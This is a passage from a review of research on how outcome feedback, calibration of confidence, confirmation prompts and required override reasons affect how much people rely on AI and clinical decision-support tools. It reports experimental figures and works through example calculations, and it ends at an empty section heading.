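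Accepting that error was defensible by the strategy standard described earlier, which judges a decision by what the person could have expected. The students had seen the model get four out of four questions right, including two on which they had been confidently wrong. But their acceptance of the error shows that they had learned about the model's general accuracy without getting better at spotting a bad argument.

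A version without conversation supports this reading. Other students saw only the sentence "The correct answer is" followed by an option. With feedback, they adopted the wrong answer 25% of the time after a good record and 6% after a bad one. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%. Conversation was more persuasive overall, but it did not reliably change the effect of the record on the main measure. Students apparently used the record to decide whether to follow the source, even when they had arguments to evaluate.

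The first experiment tested discernment more directly. All 123 students received feedback, and in the last conversation the model argued for the right answer with some and the wrong answer with others. It convinced them 76% of the time when its answer was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model had a perfect record and then argued for a wrong answer, it convinced students 96% of the time. Students answered 51% of these final questions correctly before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

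The students felt least sure about those questions. When people already knew something about the subject, they resisted false answers better than true ones. Pooling conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when right than when wrong for people who started out 90% confident, and about one point more persuasive for those who started out 50% confident. Feedback wasn't necessary for this. In the third experiment, the model persuaded students who never saw a correct answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong.

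The chatbot results also help explain why feedback can raise or lower reliance. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants sided with the model in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before they knew anything about its record. By the last conversation, they sided with it in 90% of disagreements if all four of its earlier answers had been right and 55% if only two had been. Reliance that starts so high has more room to fall than to rise. In the speed-dating experiments, participants started with their own estimates and learned that the AI was more accurate, so they relied on it more. In both cases, people shifted their reliance towards what the AI's overall record suggested.

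### Correcting the AI's confidence and the user's

Feedback might do more if it helped users interpret a signal that varies from case to case, such as the AI's stated confidence. If that confidence averages 80% but the AI is right only 70% of the time, a user who has seen enough outcomes could subtract about ten points from each figure and still use the differences between figures to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

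Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without feedback. In the second, another 126 learned the correct answer after each practice photograph and saw overall scores at the end. They also read a statement that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Nobody received feedback on the 30 photographs that followed.

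With the help, the proportion of participants who correctly identified an overconfident AI rose from 26% to 74%, and the proportion who correctly identified an underconfident AI rose from 29% to 76%. With the overconfident AI, the rate of misuse (following wrong advice) fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but the rate of disuse (rejecting right advice) rose from 73.2% to 80.4%. The AI's advice improved participants' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points without the help and 8.0 points with it, which is not a reliable difference.

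Participants seem to have concluded that an AI with inaccurate confidence figures must also give poor answers. Their trust in its predictions fell even when the AI was underconfident, although they had read that such an AI is right more often than its confidence figures indicate. They could have allowed for the errors in the confidence figures and kept following the answers, but they relied less on both.

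The results don't isolate the effect of seeing outcomes. Li and colleagues combined feedback with a statement that revealed the diagnosis, so the large rise in recognition may be due mostly to the statement. They also compared two separate experiments instead of randomly assigning the help within one.

Users' confidence in their own answers also varies from case to case, and when they misjudge their own ability, it affects how much they rely on the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Outcome feedback could correct that overestimate without changing their opinion of the AI.

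In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a feedback session in which participants predicted people's incomes from their profiles and stated how confident they were. After each of 20 predictions, participants saw the correct answer and a label marking them as overconfident, underconfident or about right. At the end, they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

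To measure the mismatch, Ma and colleagues grouped predictions into bands of similar confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of predictions in the band × gap between accuracy and average confidence in the band)

Suppose someone makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and gets seven right, and ten with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first band and zero in the second. Each band contains half the predictions, so the error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1. An error of zero would mean that the person's confidence matched their accuracy in every band.

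In the main experiment, 57 people went through the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then made predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. The session reduced calibration error. When participants disagreed with the AI, those who had done the session more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence. Their final answers were more accurate and their underreliance was lower, but their overreliance did not change.

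Much of this improvement probably came from practice at guessing incomes rather than from learning to choose case by case when to follow the AI. The session gave participants 20 predictions to make, with correct answers. Those who had it were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, better than the AI itself, and seeing the advice didn't reliably raise their accuracy. Ma and colleagues also used the broad count of underreliance, which ignores the person's first answer. People who are right more often on their own agree with right advice more often, so this count falls even if the advice has no influence on them. The two groups were not reliably different on the stricter measure, which is accuracy in cases where the first answer and the advice differed.

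Siding with the more confident party leads to errors when that party is wrong. Participants who had been through the feedback session made fewer errors than those who had not when the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, but more errors when it was confident and wrong or unconfident and right. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the AI's confidence before the user's. Even a well-calibrated AI is wrong in one out of ten cases where it states 90% confidence, and someone who sides with the more confident party will usually accept its answer in those cases.

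### Level or accuracy?

Outcome feedback clearly changes how much people rely on an AI, but there is little evidence so far that it makes them better at choosing which advice to reject. The 74 studies do not rule out an improvement when the AI also gives explanations, but the randomised experiments found no sign of one.

One reason may be that the experiments were too short. Participants saw four outcomes before the final question in the chatbot experiments, 12 in the speed-dating experiments and 20 in the income feedback session. That is enough to form an impression of whether an AI is generally good, but rarely enough to find out where it fails. With the tool that is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children, a doctor who sees results for five of each has about a one-in-five chance of seeing it do at least as well with the children. With 50 of each, that chance is close to zero. Even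 then, the doctor has to think of comparing patients by age, when the errors could instead have depended on symptoms or medical history.

The experiments also gave participants little chance to learn which kinds of question the AI was likely to get wrong. In the experiment that randomised feedback, the chatbot's early answers were either all right or all wrong, so they didn't show it to be less reliable on some kinds of question than on others. A fairer test would use an AI whose errors follow a visible pattern.

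A hospital can collect these results much faster than any one doctor. If each of 200 doctors treats five adults and five children, the hospital has 1,000 results for each group and can measure the difference accurately. If outcomes are known soon enough, it could then show doctors the tool's record for patients like the one they are treating. Neither Ahn and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues gave participants such a breakdown. They showed results one at a time and left participants to find any pattern themselves, as a doctor must when blood test results simply arrive one by one.

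## Does asking users to confirm correctness improve their judgement?

People in the experiments on outcome feedback eventually saw the right answers. Asking users to confirm correctness does not, on its own, give them any new facts about the case or the tool, so it can improve their judgement only by making them think again.

Asking users to confirm that an output is correct may help them notice errors they missed through inattention, but it can't help them notice errors they don't know enough to recognise. A doctor who skims the output "probably dengue fever" might notice, when asked to press "right" or "wrong", that the patient hasn't been anywhere with dengue. But a doctor who doesn't know that another disease causes the same symptoms will look again, find nothing wrong and press "right".

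Asking users to confirm correctness can also make them reject more of a tool's right answers. When the tool is usually right, a small increase in these rejections can cancel a large improvement in catching mistakes. Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Having to mark each answer leads a user to reject five more of the 20 wrong answers, but also five more of the 80 right ones. The user catches an extra quarter of the tool's mistakes and loses only an extra one in 16 of its correct answers, yet the final score is the same.

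### Asking doctors whether the diagnosis is on the list

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested the effect of such a question on doctors at a Japanese university hospital. The study used AI Monshin, a program that questions patients on a tablet, summarises their medical history and lists ten possible diagnoses. More than 1,400 medical facilities in Japan use it. Twenty doctors read 20 cases drawn from real patients and had three minutes per case to write down one to three diagnoses. The AI's list included the true diagnosis in ten of the cases. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also had to say whether they believed the correct diagnosis was on the list.

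The doctors who answered this question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. With only ten doctors in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is still evidence against a large benefit. Sakamoto and colleagues planned the study to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about four points to a loss of about 13. The question may have added little because the other doctors had the same list and may have been judging it anyway.

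The doctors' answers were right 61.5% of the time. Ten doctors read 20 cases each, which gives 200 answers:

| | Doctor said the diagnosis was on the list | Doctor said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on the list | 87 | 13 |
| Diagnosis missing | 64 | 36 |

The doctors had some ability to tell good lists from bad ones, since they approved 87% of the lists that contained the diagnosis and 64% of those that didn't. But a developer who counted each "yes" as a success would credit the AI with 151 good lists out of 200, when the true number was 100.

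Doctors' "no" answers, which meant the diagnosis was missing from the AI's list, were right in 36 of 49 cases (73%), while their "yes" answers were right only 58% of the time. The accuracy of a "no" depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the same doctors had judged lists that included the diagnosis 75% of the time, slightly fewer than half of their "no" answers would have been right, because they would have had fewer bad lists to find and more good ones to reject by mistake.

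After the last case, all the doctors estimated how accurate the AI's lists were. The typical estimate was 72.5% among doctors who had been asked to mark whether the lists were correct and 45% among those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but Sakamoto and colleagues suspect that judging an AI without any objective indicator of its accuracy can make people overconfident in it, possibly because they treat their own marks as evidence of its accuracy. The doctors who marked the lists had approved about 75% of them, close to their later estimate.

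### Why right answers went with right diagnoses

Doctors correctly diagnosed 54.5% of the cases for which they answered the confirmation question correctly, and 20.8% of those for which they answered it wrongly. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that more accurate confirmation could lead to better diagnoses, but the gap could exist even if answering the question had no effect.

One reason is that the same knowledge helps with both tasks. A doctor who recognises appendicitis can write it down and see whether it is on the list, while one who has no idea what is wrong is likely to fail at both.

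The AI's list also affects both results. Of the 123 correct answers, 87 came from cases where the list included the diagnosis, so the doctor could simply pick it. Of the 77 wrong answers, 64 came from cases where the list did not include it. If doctors had diagnosed 70% of cases correctly when the list included the diagnosis and 13% when it didn't, regardless of how they answered the question, their overall accuracy would have been 41.5%, as it was in the study. They would have diagnosed 53% of cases correctly after a correct answer and 23% after a wrong one. These hypothetical rates reproduce nearly all of the observed gap while assuming that confirmation has no effect.

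Sakamoto and colleagues adjusted for how common the disease was, how typical its symptoms were, and the doctor's sex and experience. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still 5.9 times as high when the doctor answered the confirmation question correctly. But they didn't adjust for whether the AI's list included the correct diagnosis. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups doesn't have this problem, and it showed no benefit from asking.

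### Marking an error and correcting it

Some tools ask users to correct an output as well as judge it. Honeycutt and colleagues found that people trusted an image-recognition system less after correcting its errors, which is sometimes relevant to simple right-or-wrong marks, but only indirectly. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces, with errors in 18 of the photographs. Everyone marked each result right or wrong. One group also deleted misplaced boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the system would learn from these corrections. Since everyone marked the results, that group's lower trust came from making corrections, or from believing that the system was learning, in addition to any effect of marking.

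The same researchers later tried to separate these two explanations. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. The first used the face-detection task again, with 107 people. Some only marked the results, while others also corrected them. In each group, some expected the system to update itself between rounds and others did not. The system was actually right 80% of the time in every round.

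Believing that the system was learning made no reliable difference to any measure. People who made corrections were more likely to think that the system had got worse. They also tended to estimate its accuracy as lower, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their trust was not reliably lower. These results are weaker than those from 2020 and than the paper's abstract implies. They are also not independent of the 2020 results, because the researchers reused that data for two of the four groups.

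The other two experiments used text, with 144 online workers in one and 94 university students in the other. A classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and showed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants corrected its wrong labels and rated how relevant the words were. Others also chose words they considered better. Neither trust nor estimated accuracy depended reliably on how much feedback people gave. Estimates of accuracy, which had fallen in the face-detection task, rose from the first round to the last, although the classifier's true accuracy stayed at 80%.

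Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the corrections are. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so moving it draws attention to an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage, and choosing them may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. The text classifier also gave reasons for its decisions and the face detector didn't, which alone might explain why people grew more favourable towards the classifier. The labels "history" and "computer science" were also no more subjective than the location of a face.

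None of these experiments isolates the effect of simply marking outputs right or wrong, because none had a group that used the system without judging its outputs. Participants in the "no feedback" groups also reviewed the classifier's decisions, for what they believed was quality control. The researchers excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the right outputs or more than a quarter of the wrong ones, so the remaining participants usually recognised the errors, unlike the Japanese doctors, who missed most of the bad lists.

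### Better calibrated or merely lower?

If a tool is right 80% of the time, a user who lowers their estimate of its accuracy from 95% to 85% becomes more accurate, but one who lowers it from 80% to 70% becomes less accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues describe the people who made corrections in their 2020 study as underestimating the system, which suggests that their trust had become less accurate. Participants never made decisions with the AI's help, so the experiments can't show whether lower trust led anyone to reject more wrong advice.

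*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) also measured reliance. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, ten at the start and ten at the end. They judged each review before and after seeing the AI's advice, which came with the influential words highlighted. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set. Between the two sets, 177 of the participants did eight "debugging" exercises, in which they marked the AI's advice right or wrong and adjusted the highlighting where they thought it was misleading. After each exercise they learned whether the advice had been correct. This should have helped more than marking alone, since it combined a careful check with outcome feedback.

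| | Before the exercises | After the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |

The figures in the last two rows both fell, whereas they would have risen if the exercises had made people more discerning. Participants missed more good advice and were no better at resisting bad advice, though only the fall in correct answers was statistically reliable. Participants also rated the exercises as mentally demanding.

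The participants had little reason to become more sceptical of the AI. Before the exercises, they estimated that it was right about six times out of ten, when it was right eight times. Afterwards, their average estimate was almost the same. The exercises may have discouraged them from raising their estimate, because the AI was wrong in four of the eight exercises. Practice cases chosen to show a tool's weaknesses can easily make users underestimate its overall accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may explain why people relied on it less.

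Tiredness may also have contributed, since the whole session took 51 minutes on average. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks, with no marking and no answers, and He and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in how much reliance changed. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that debugging helps, but it doesn't establish that debugging is why people did worse.

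### Asking for more than a mark

Sakamoto and colleagues suggest replacing "is this right?" with a more specific question, such as "where does the AI's list conflict with the patient's symptoms?" They cite earlier research in which this kind of specific reflection helped doctors.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six additions to an AI that advised on meals for people with diabetes, each with 18 of the 108 participants. In the "human feedback" version, people stated how confident they were in their own answer and how confident they thought the AI was. Across the study, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 initially correct answers when the AI then suggested something wrong.

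Stating these confidence levels raised Chen and colleagues' measure of engagement but didn't reliably improve accuracy. Participants rated this version lower than written explanations for ease of use, trust and comfort. Chen and colleagues don't report separate rates of overreliance and underreliance for this version, so the lower trust could have come with better judgement about bad advice, worse judgement about good advice, or neither. Groups of 18 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

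There is better evidence for making people think before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested their three cognitive forcing designs (answering first, requesting the advice, or waiting 30 seconds for it) in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The results for picking the ingredient were:

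| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that people's accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The forcing designs seem to have made people considerably better at resisting bad advice but slightly worse at using good advice. That trade-off would be worthwhile in a hospital where a wrong treatment does much more harm than a missed suggestion, but not where both errors do equal harm.

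When the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did far worse than people who had no AI. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice, but not harder to use for the task. Among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, the share who got the whole task right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%, but among those who enjoy it less, it rose from 3% to 6%, which is not a reliable increase. The people least inclined to check an AI's answer may therefore benefit least from forcing designs.

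Timing may explain why these designs reduced overreliance when the question to the Japanese doctors apparently did not help. Forcing designs let users form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer, whereas a correctness confirmation comes after they have seen it, when it may already have shaped what they think. This explanation is tentative because no experiment here compares the two directly and the tasks were very different.

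A more searching question might still help after the output appears, particularly for long texts, where users can't easily work out the whole answer themselves first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. Everyone rated how ready the work was to use, which is a kind of correctness confirmation. One group then had to identify an assumption behind a step in the AI's plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and commented on it, and the researchers checked the comments to see whether each person had found the error.

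People who examined assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who considered what might go wrong missed the most. These two groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group with no extra question. The assumptions question may have helped, the what-if question may have distracted people from the errors, or both. The groups did not differ reliably in underreliance or in the overall mental workload of the tasks.

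Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions is the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but another of their own analyses casts doubt on this. In the simple percentages, the assumptions group judged the work correctly most often. In a statistical model that accounted for differences between tasks and participants, the same group came last, and its odds of a correct judgement were less than half those of the group asked no extra question. The paper doesn't resolve this contradiction. Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, although those who answered both were not reliably better at finding errors than those who answered neither.

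## Does requiring a reason for an override improve decisions?

A doctor who has to explain an override may notice a weak decision in time to change it, and the explanation may help the developer find a fault in the tool. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from hospital alerts that follow written rules, such as warnings about two drugs that interact badly. Doctors see the same alerts repeatedly and often decide what to do before they finish reading. They may give more thought to an unfamiliar AI recommendation, but they may also find it harder to explain what is wrong with it, because a predictive model has no written rule to object to.

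### What doctors give as reasons

At 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, doctors who ordered a risky pair of drugs saw an alert and had to cancel the order or choose a reason for going ahead. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 of these overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. The prescribers gave these reasons:

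| Reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 218 | 43.9% |
| Will change the dose as the alert advises | 84 | 16.9% |
| "Other", with no explanation | 80 | 16.1% |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 15.7% |
| "Other", with a typed explanation | 18 | 3.6% |
| More than one of the listed reasons | 16 | 3.2% |
| No reasonable alternatives | 2 | 0.4% |

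A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged about a third of the overrides (158) inappropriate. In 45 of these, the drugs could cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and in 34 they could cause serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to too much serotonin. The panel judged the drug combinations, not the reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how many reasons were bad. The figure also covers only the doctors who overrode most, not typical ones.

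For the other 338 overrides, Slight and colleagues checked the patients' records to see whether the doctors had done what they said. Of 121 promises to monitor the patient, only 43 led to the necessary test within the time allowed, which was three weeks for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin, even though the software let doctors order follow-up tests while dismissing the alert. Doctors kept 21 of 35 promises to adjust the dose. A hospital that counted "will monitor", the most common reason, as a safe override would have been wrong about most of these patients.

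The recorded reasons could also make doctors look more careless than they were. For 70 of the 80 overrides where doctors chose "other" and typed nothing, the reviewers still found a possible explanation in the notes. In 47 cases the patient had taken both drugs before. A doctor who leaves the box empty may just not want to write the same thing twice.

Doctors might give fuller reasons if colleagues could read them. In 2019, three pilot projects at a Chicago health system made reasons visible for overrides of alerts about opioids, risky drugs for older patients and unnecessary tests. A clinician who went ahead with the order could type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, a note that no justification was given appeared instead. Clinicians still gave a reason for only 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the risky-drug alerts and 21% of the test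 alerts.

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* analyses the 560 reasons that 50 of these clinicians typed. They averaged 29 characters. Some were specific, such as "migraine unresponsive to triptans, nsaids", which names two kinds of drug that had already failed. Others were as short as "anxiety" or "discussed", and a common one was some version of "benefits outweigh risk". Three physicians rated each reason, and the clinical appropriateness of 65% was rated uncertain.

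Most of the reasons did not show sound reasoning, but the decisions may still have been sound, because the physicians who rated the reasons saw only the typed text and not the rest of the record. They also had to discuss 70% of the reasons before agreeing on a rating. A supervisor reading a list of override reasons would likewise have to open the patients' records to judge whether the doctors were right.

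### Using overrides to repair alerts

Removing the alerts that doctors override most is a risky way to cut useless alerts, because doctors also override many useful ones. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In one study, doctors in a group of outpatient clinics overrode 78% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and reviewers considered only 29% of those overrides appropriate. In another, hospital doctors overrode 83% of drug-allergy alerts, and reviewers considered 96.5% of those overrides appropriate. Although the override rates were similar, most of the kidney alerts were right and doctors needed to take them more seriously, while most of the allergy alerts wasted doctors' time.

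Across the review, average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of appropriate overrides from 29% to 100%. Some of this variation probably arises because each research team wrote its own criteria. Poly and colleagues recommend first fixing the alerts whose overrides are mostly appropriate, including allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. To do this, a hospital must have someone check a sample of patients' records for each type of alert.

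Records can also reveal overrides that the software has missed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. According to the software's log, doctors had overridden 200 and changed their order after the other 182. But in many of those 182 cases, the doctor had deleted the order and then placed it again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total to 355.

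Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts across the whole system were probably appropriate more often. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about the alerts, and less about the doctors' responses. Still, even an established system can perform this badly for some drugs. Knowing that a doctor overrode a particular alert also tells us little about whether it was appropriate, because 7% of the alerts were appropriate when the log recorded an override and 7.7% when it didn't.

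Written reasons can be more informative. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky Comments*, looked at 120 alert rules on which doctors at a Boston health system had left at least ten comments. They read a sample of the comments for each rule and found that 62 of the rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. They then tested whether software could find the broken rules. Ranking rules by the number of comments worked no better than chance. Ranking them by words that suggested annoyance worked much better, and 16 of the top 20 rules were broken. Developers can therefore learn a lot from doctors' comments, even those that are rude and too short to justify a decision.

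The Chicago reasons had a similar use. Some clinicians typed a diagnosis, such as a history of prostate cancer, that would have prevented the alert if it had been in the right part of the patient's record. The hospital could change the rule to look for the diagnosis in other parts of the record. But the researchers point out that typed reasons can't reveal alerts that should have appeared and didn't.

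The options developers offer also affect what they learn. The Harvard practices listed no reason that let a doctor say the alert was wrong. Other hospitals in Poly and colleagues' review offered options such as "clinically irrelevant alert" or recorded complaints that the medication list was out of date. Developers can identify a different repair from each of those responses, which they can't do from "will monitor".

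Fixing the alerts for a few drugs can make a large difference. In Slight and colleagues' sample, eight drugs accounted for about three-quarters of the overridden alerts, and the cholesterol drug simvastatin alone accounted for a fifth. But removing unhelpful alerts doesn't guarantee that doctors will follow the useful ones. The Harvard practices had already spent years removing unhelpful alerts, and doctors there still overrode 60% of those that required a reason.

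### Trials of required reasons

None of the evidence so far compares doctors who had to give a reason with similar doctors who did not. The best-known comparison is a trial of antibiotic prescribing by Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. They randomly assigned 47 practices, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three measures for 18 months:

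- Suggested alternatives: when a clinician entered a diagnosis that antibiotics don't help, such as a common cold, the software listed other treatments.
- Accountable justification: a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic anyway had to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record. A blank answer produced a note that the clinician had given no justification.
- Peer comparison: clinicians received regular emails telling them whether they were among the "top performers", who wrote the fewest inappropriate prescriptions.

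| | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Requiring a visible reason clearly reduced inappropriate prescribing, but it is less clear that it worked better than suggesting alternatives. The two effects differed by only two percentage points. Only the effect of requiring a reason was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the difference between the two is reliable. Peer comparison also had a significant effect, and it didn't interrupt clinicians while they were making decisions.

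In the year after the same team switched the measures off, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had required reasons, while it continued to fall in the control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8% (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017). Clinicians seem to have responded to the prompt itself, or to the prospect of colleagues reading what they wrote. If typing reasons had taught them to make better decisions, the improvement should have lasted longer.

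The trial was also an unusually easy test of override justifications. It covered infections that antibiotics are almost never the right treatment for, so the advice was nearly always correct and almost any fall in overrides was an improvement. If an AI tool is wrong in 10% or 40% of cases, a fall in overrides could also mean that users are accepting more wrong advice.

Other trials tested alerts that required a response but did not ask doctors to justify themselves to colleagues. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues published two in 2010, both about warfarin. In *Randomized Clinical Trial of a Customized Electronic Alert Requiring an Affirmative Response*, they tested a warning against combining warfarin with certain painkillers. Doctors who had to respond to the warning gave up the order in 25% of cases, compared with 28% for doctors who saw a standard alert that they could ignore. Requiring a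 response made no reliable difference, at least in that setting.

The other trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from combining warfarin with a common antibiotic. It had a much larger effect. After 57% of the alerts, doctors did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. The ten-minute limit may also have made the alert look more effective than it was, since doctors who reordered the drug later still counted as having complied.

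Together these trials suggest that the strength of the demand matters, but that a strong demand can also prevent good overrides. The warfarin trials measured whether doctors obeyed the alert, not whether they became better at deciding when to obey it.

### Accountability and automation bias

Psychologists have tested more directly whether accountability makes people check an automated aid. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such an aid instead of looking at other available information. It can lead people to act on a wrong instruction, or to miss a problem because the aid gave no warning.

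Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice less often, than students who were not accountable or who had to justify some other part of the task. People may therefore check an aid more carefully if they expect to justify their accuracy, but not if they expect to justify something else, such as their speed.

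Experienced professionals may respond differently from students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, studied airline pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would be accountable had no reliable effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Doctors may resemble the pilots more than the students because they already answer for their patients.

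The students in Skitka and colleagues' study had to answer for whether their decisions were right, including decisions to follow the aid. The result therefore supports holding people accountable for all their decisions. It gives much less support to most override justifications, which require users to explain themselves only when they reject the tool's advice.

An example from American courts suggests that requiring a reason can also be too weak a measure to matter. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that made release without money bail the default for defendants whom a statistical risk assessment rated low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges still overrode the default more often than not, and that the law's early effects faded as they returned to their old habits. The law changed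 several things at once, so Stevenson's results don't isolate the effect of requiring a reason.

### When only disagreement requires a reason

If users can accept advice with one click but must also write a sentence to reject it, some will accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. Whether that improves decisions depends on how good the advice is.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, and users override 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The developer then requires a reason for every override, and both rates fall by half, to 30% and 5%.

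| | AI 90% right, no reason needed | AI 90% right, reason needed | AI 60% right, no reason needed | AI 60% right, reason needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 810 | 855 | 540 | 570 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 60 | 30 | 240 | 120 |
| Correct decisions | 870 | 885 | 780 | 690 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 70 | 160 | 280 |

With the better AI, users make 15 more correct decisions, but they also accept 30 more errors. With the worse AI, they make 90 fewer correct decisions and accept 120 more errors. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, the change in correct decisions is:

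change = 50p − 300(1 − p)

The first term is the number of correct recommendations that users no longer reject, and the second is the number of errors they no longer catch. The two are equal when p is 6/7, so in this example requiring a reason increases correct decisions only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

With the better AI, users originally make 150 overrides, of which 60 are right and 90 are wrong. They would do better if they never overrode the AI, so halving their overrides helps. With the worse AI, they make 240 right overrides and only 60 wrong ones, so halving them does harm. Users have not become better at telling good advice from bad in either case. If the requirement had stopped half of the wrong overrides and none of the right ones, users of the better AI would have made 915 correct decisions instead of 885.

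Even with the better AI, requiring a reason isn't always worthwhile. It prevents 45 mistaken overrides but causes users to accept 30 more wrong recommendations. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the requirement leaves users and patients worse off overall. This could easily be true of a tool that recommends surgery, since an unnecessary operation may be much worse than a short delay while a second surgeon reviews the case.

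The developer may not notice the harm. Users of the worse AI accept 850 recommendations when they must give reasons for overrides, up from 700, which would look like a large improvement on a dashboard that tracks acceptance. The requirement also halves the number of real errors in the override log, from 240 to 120, so the developer has less evidence for fixing the tool while users are accepting more of its mistakes.

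The assumption that both rates fall by half is invented, and real users might respond differently. In Seoul, where the advice was very poor, Park and colleagues judged 340 of the 355 overrides to be justified. A requirement that stopped half of each kind would have prevented about 170 justified overrides and about eight unjustified ones.

### Asking for reasons on acceptance too

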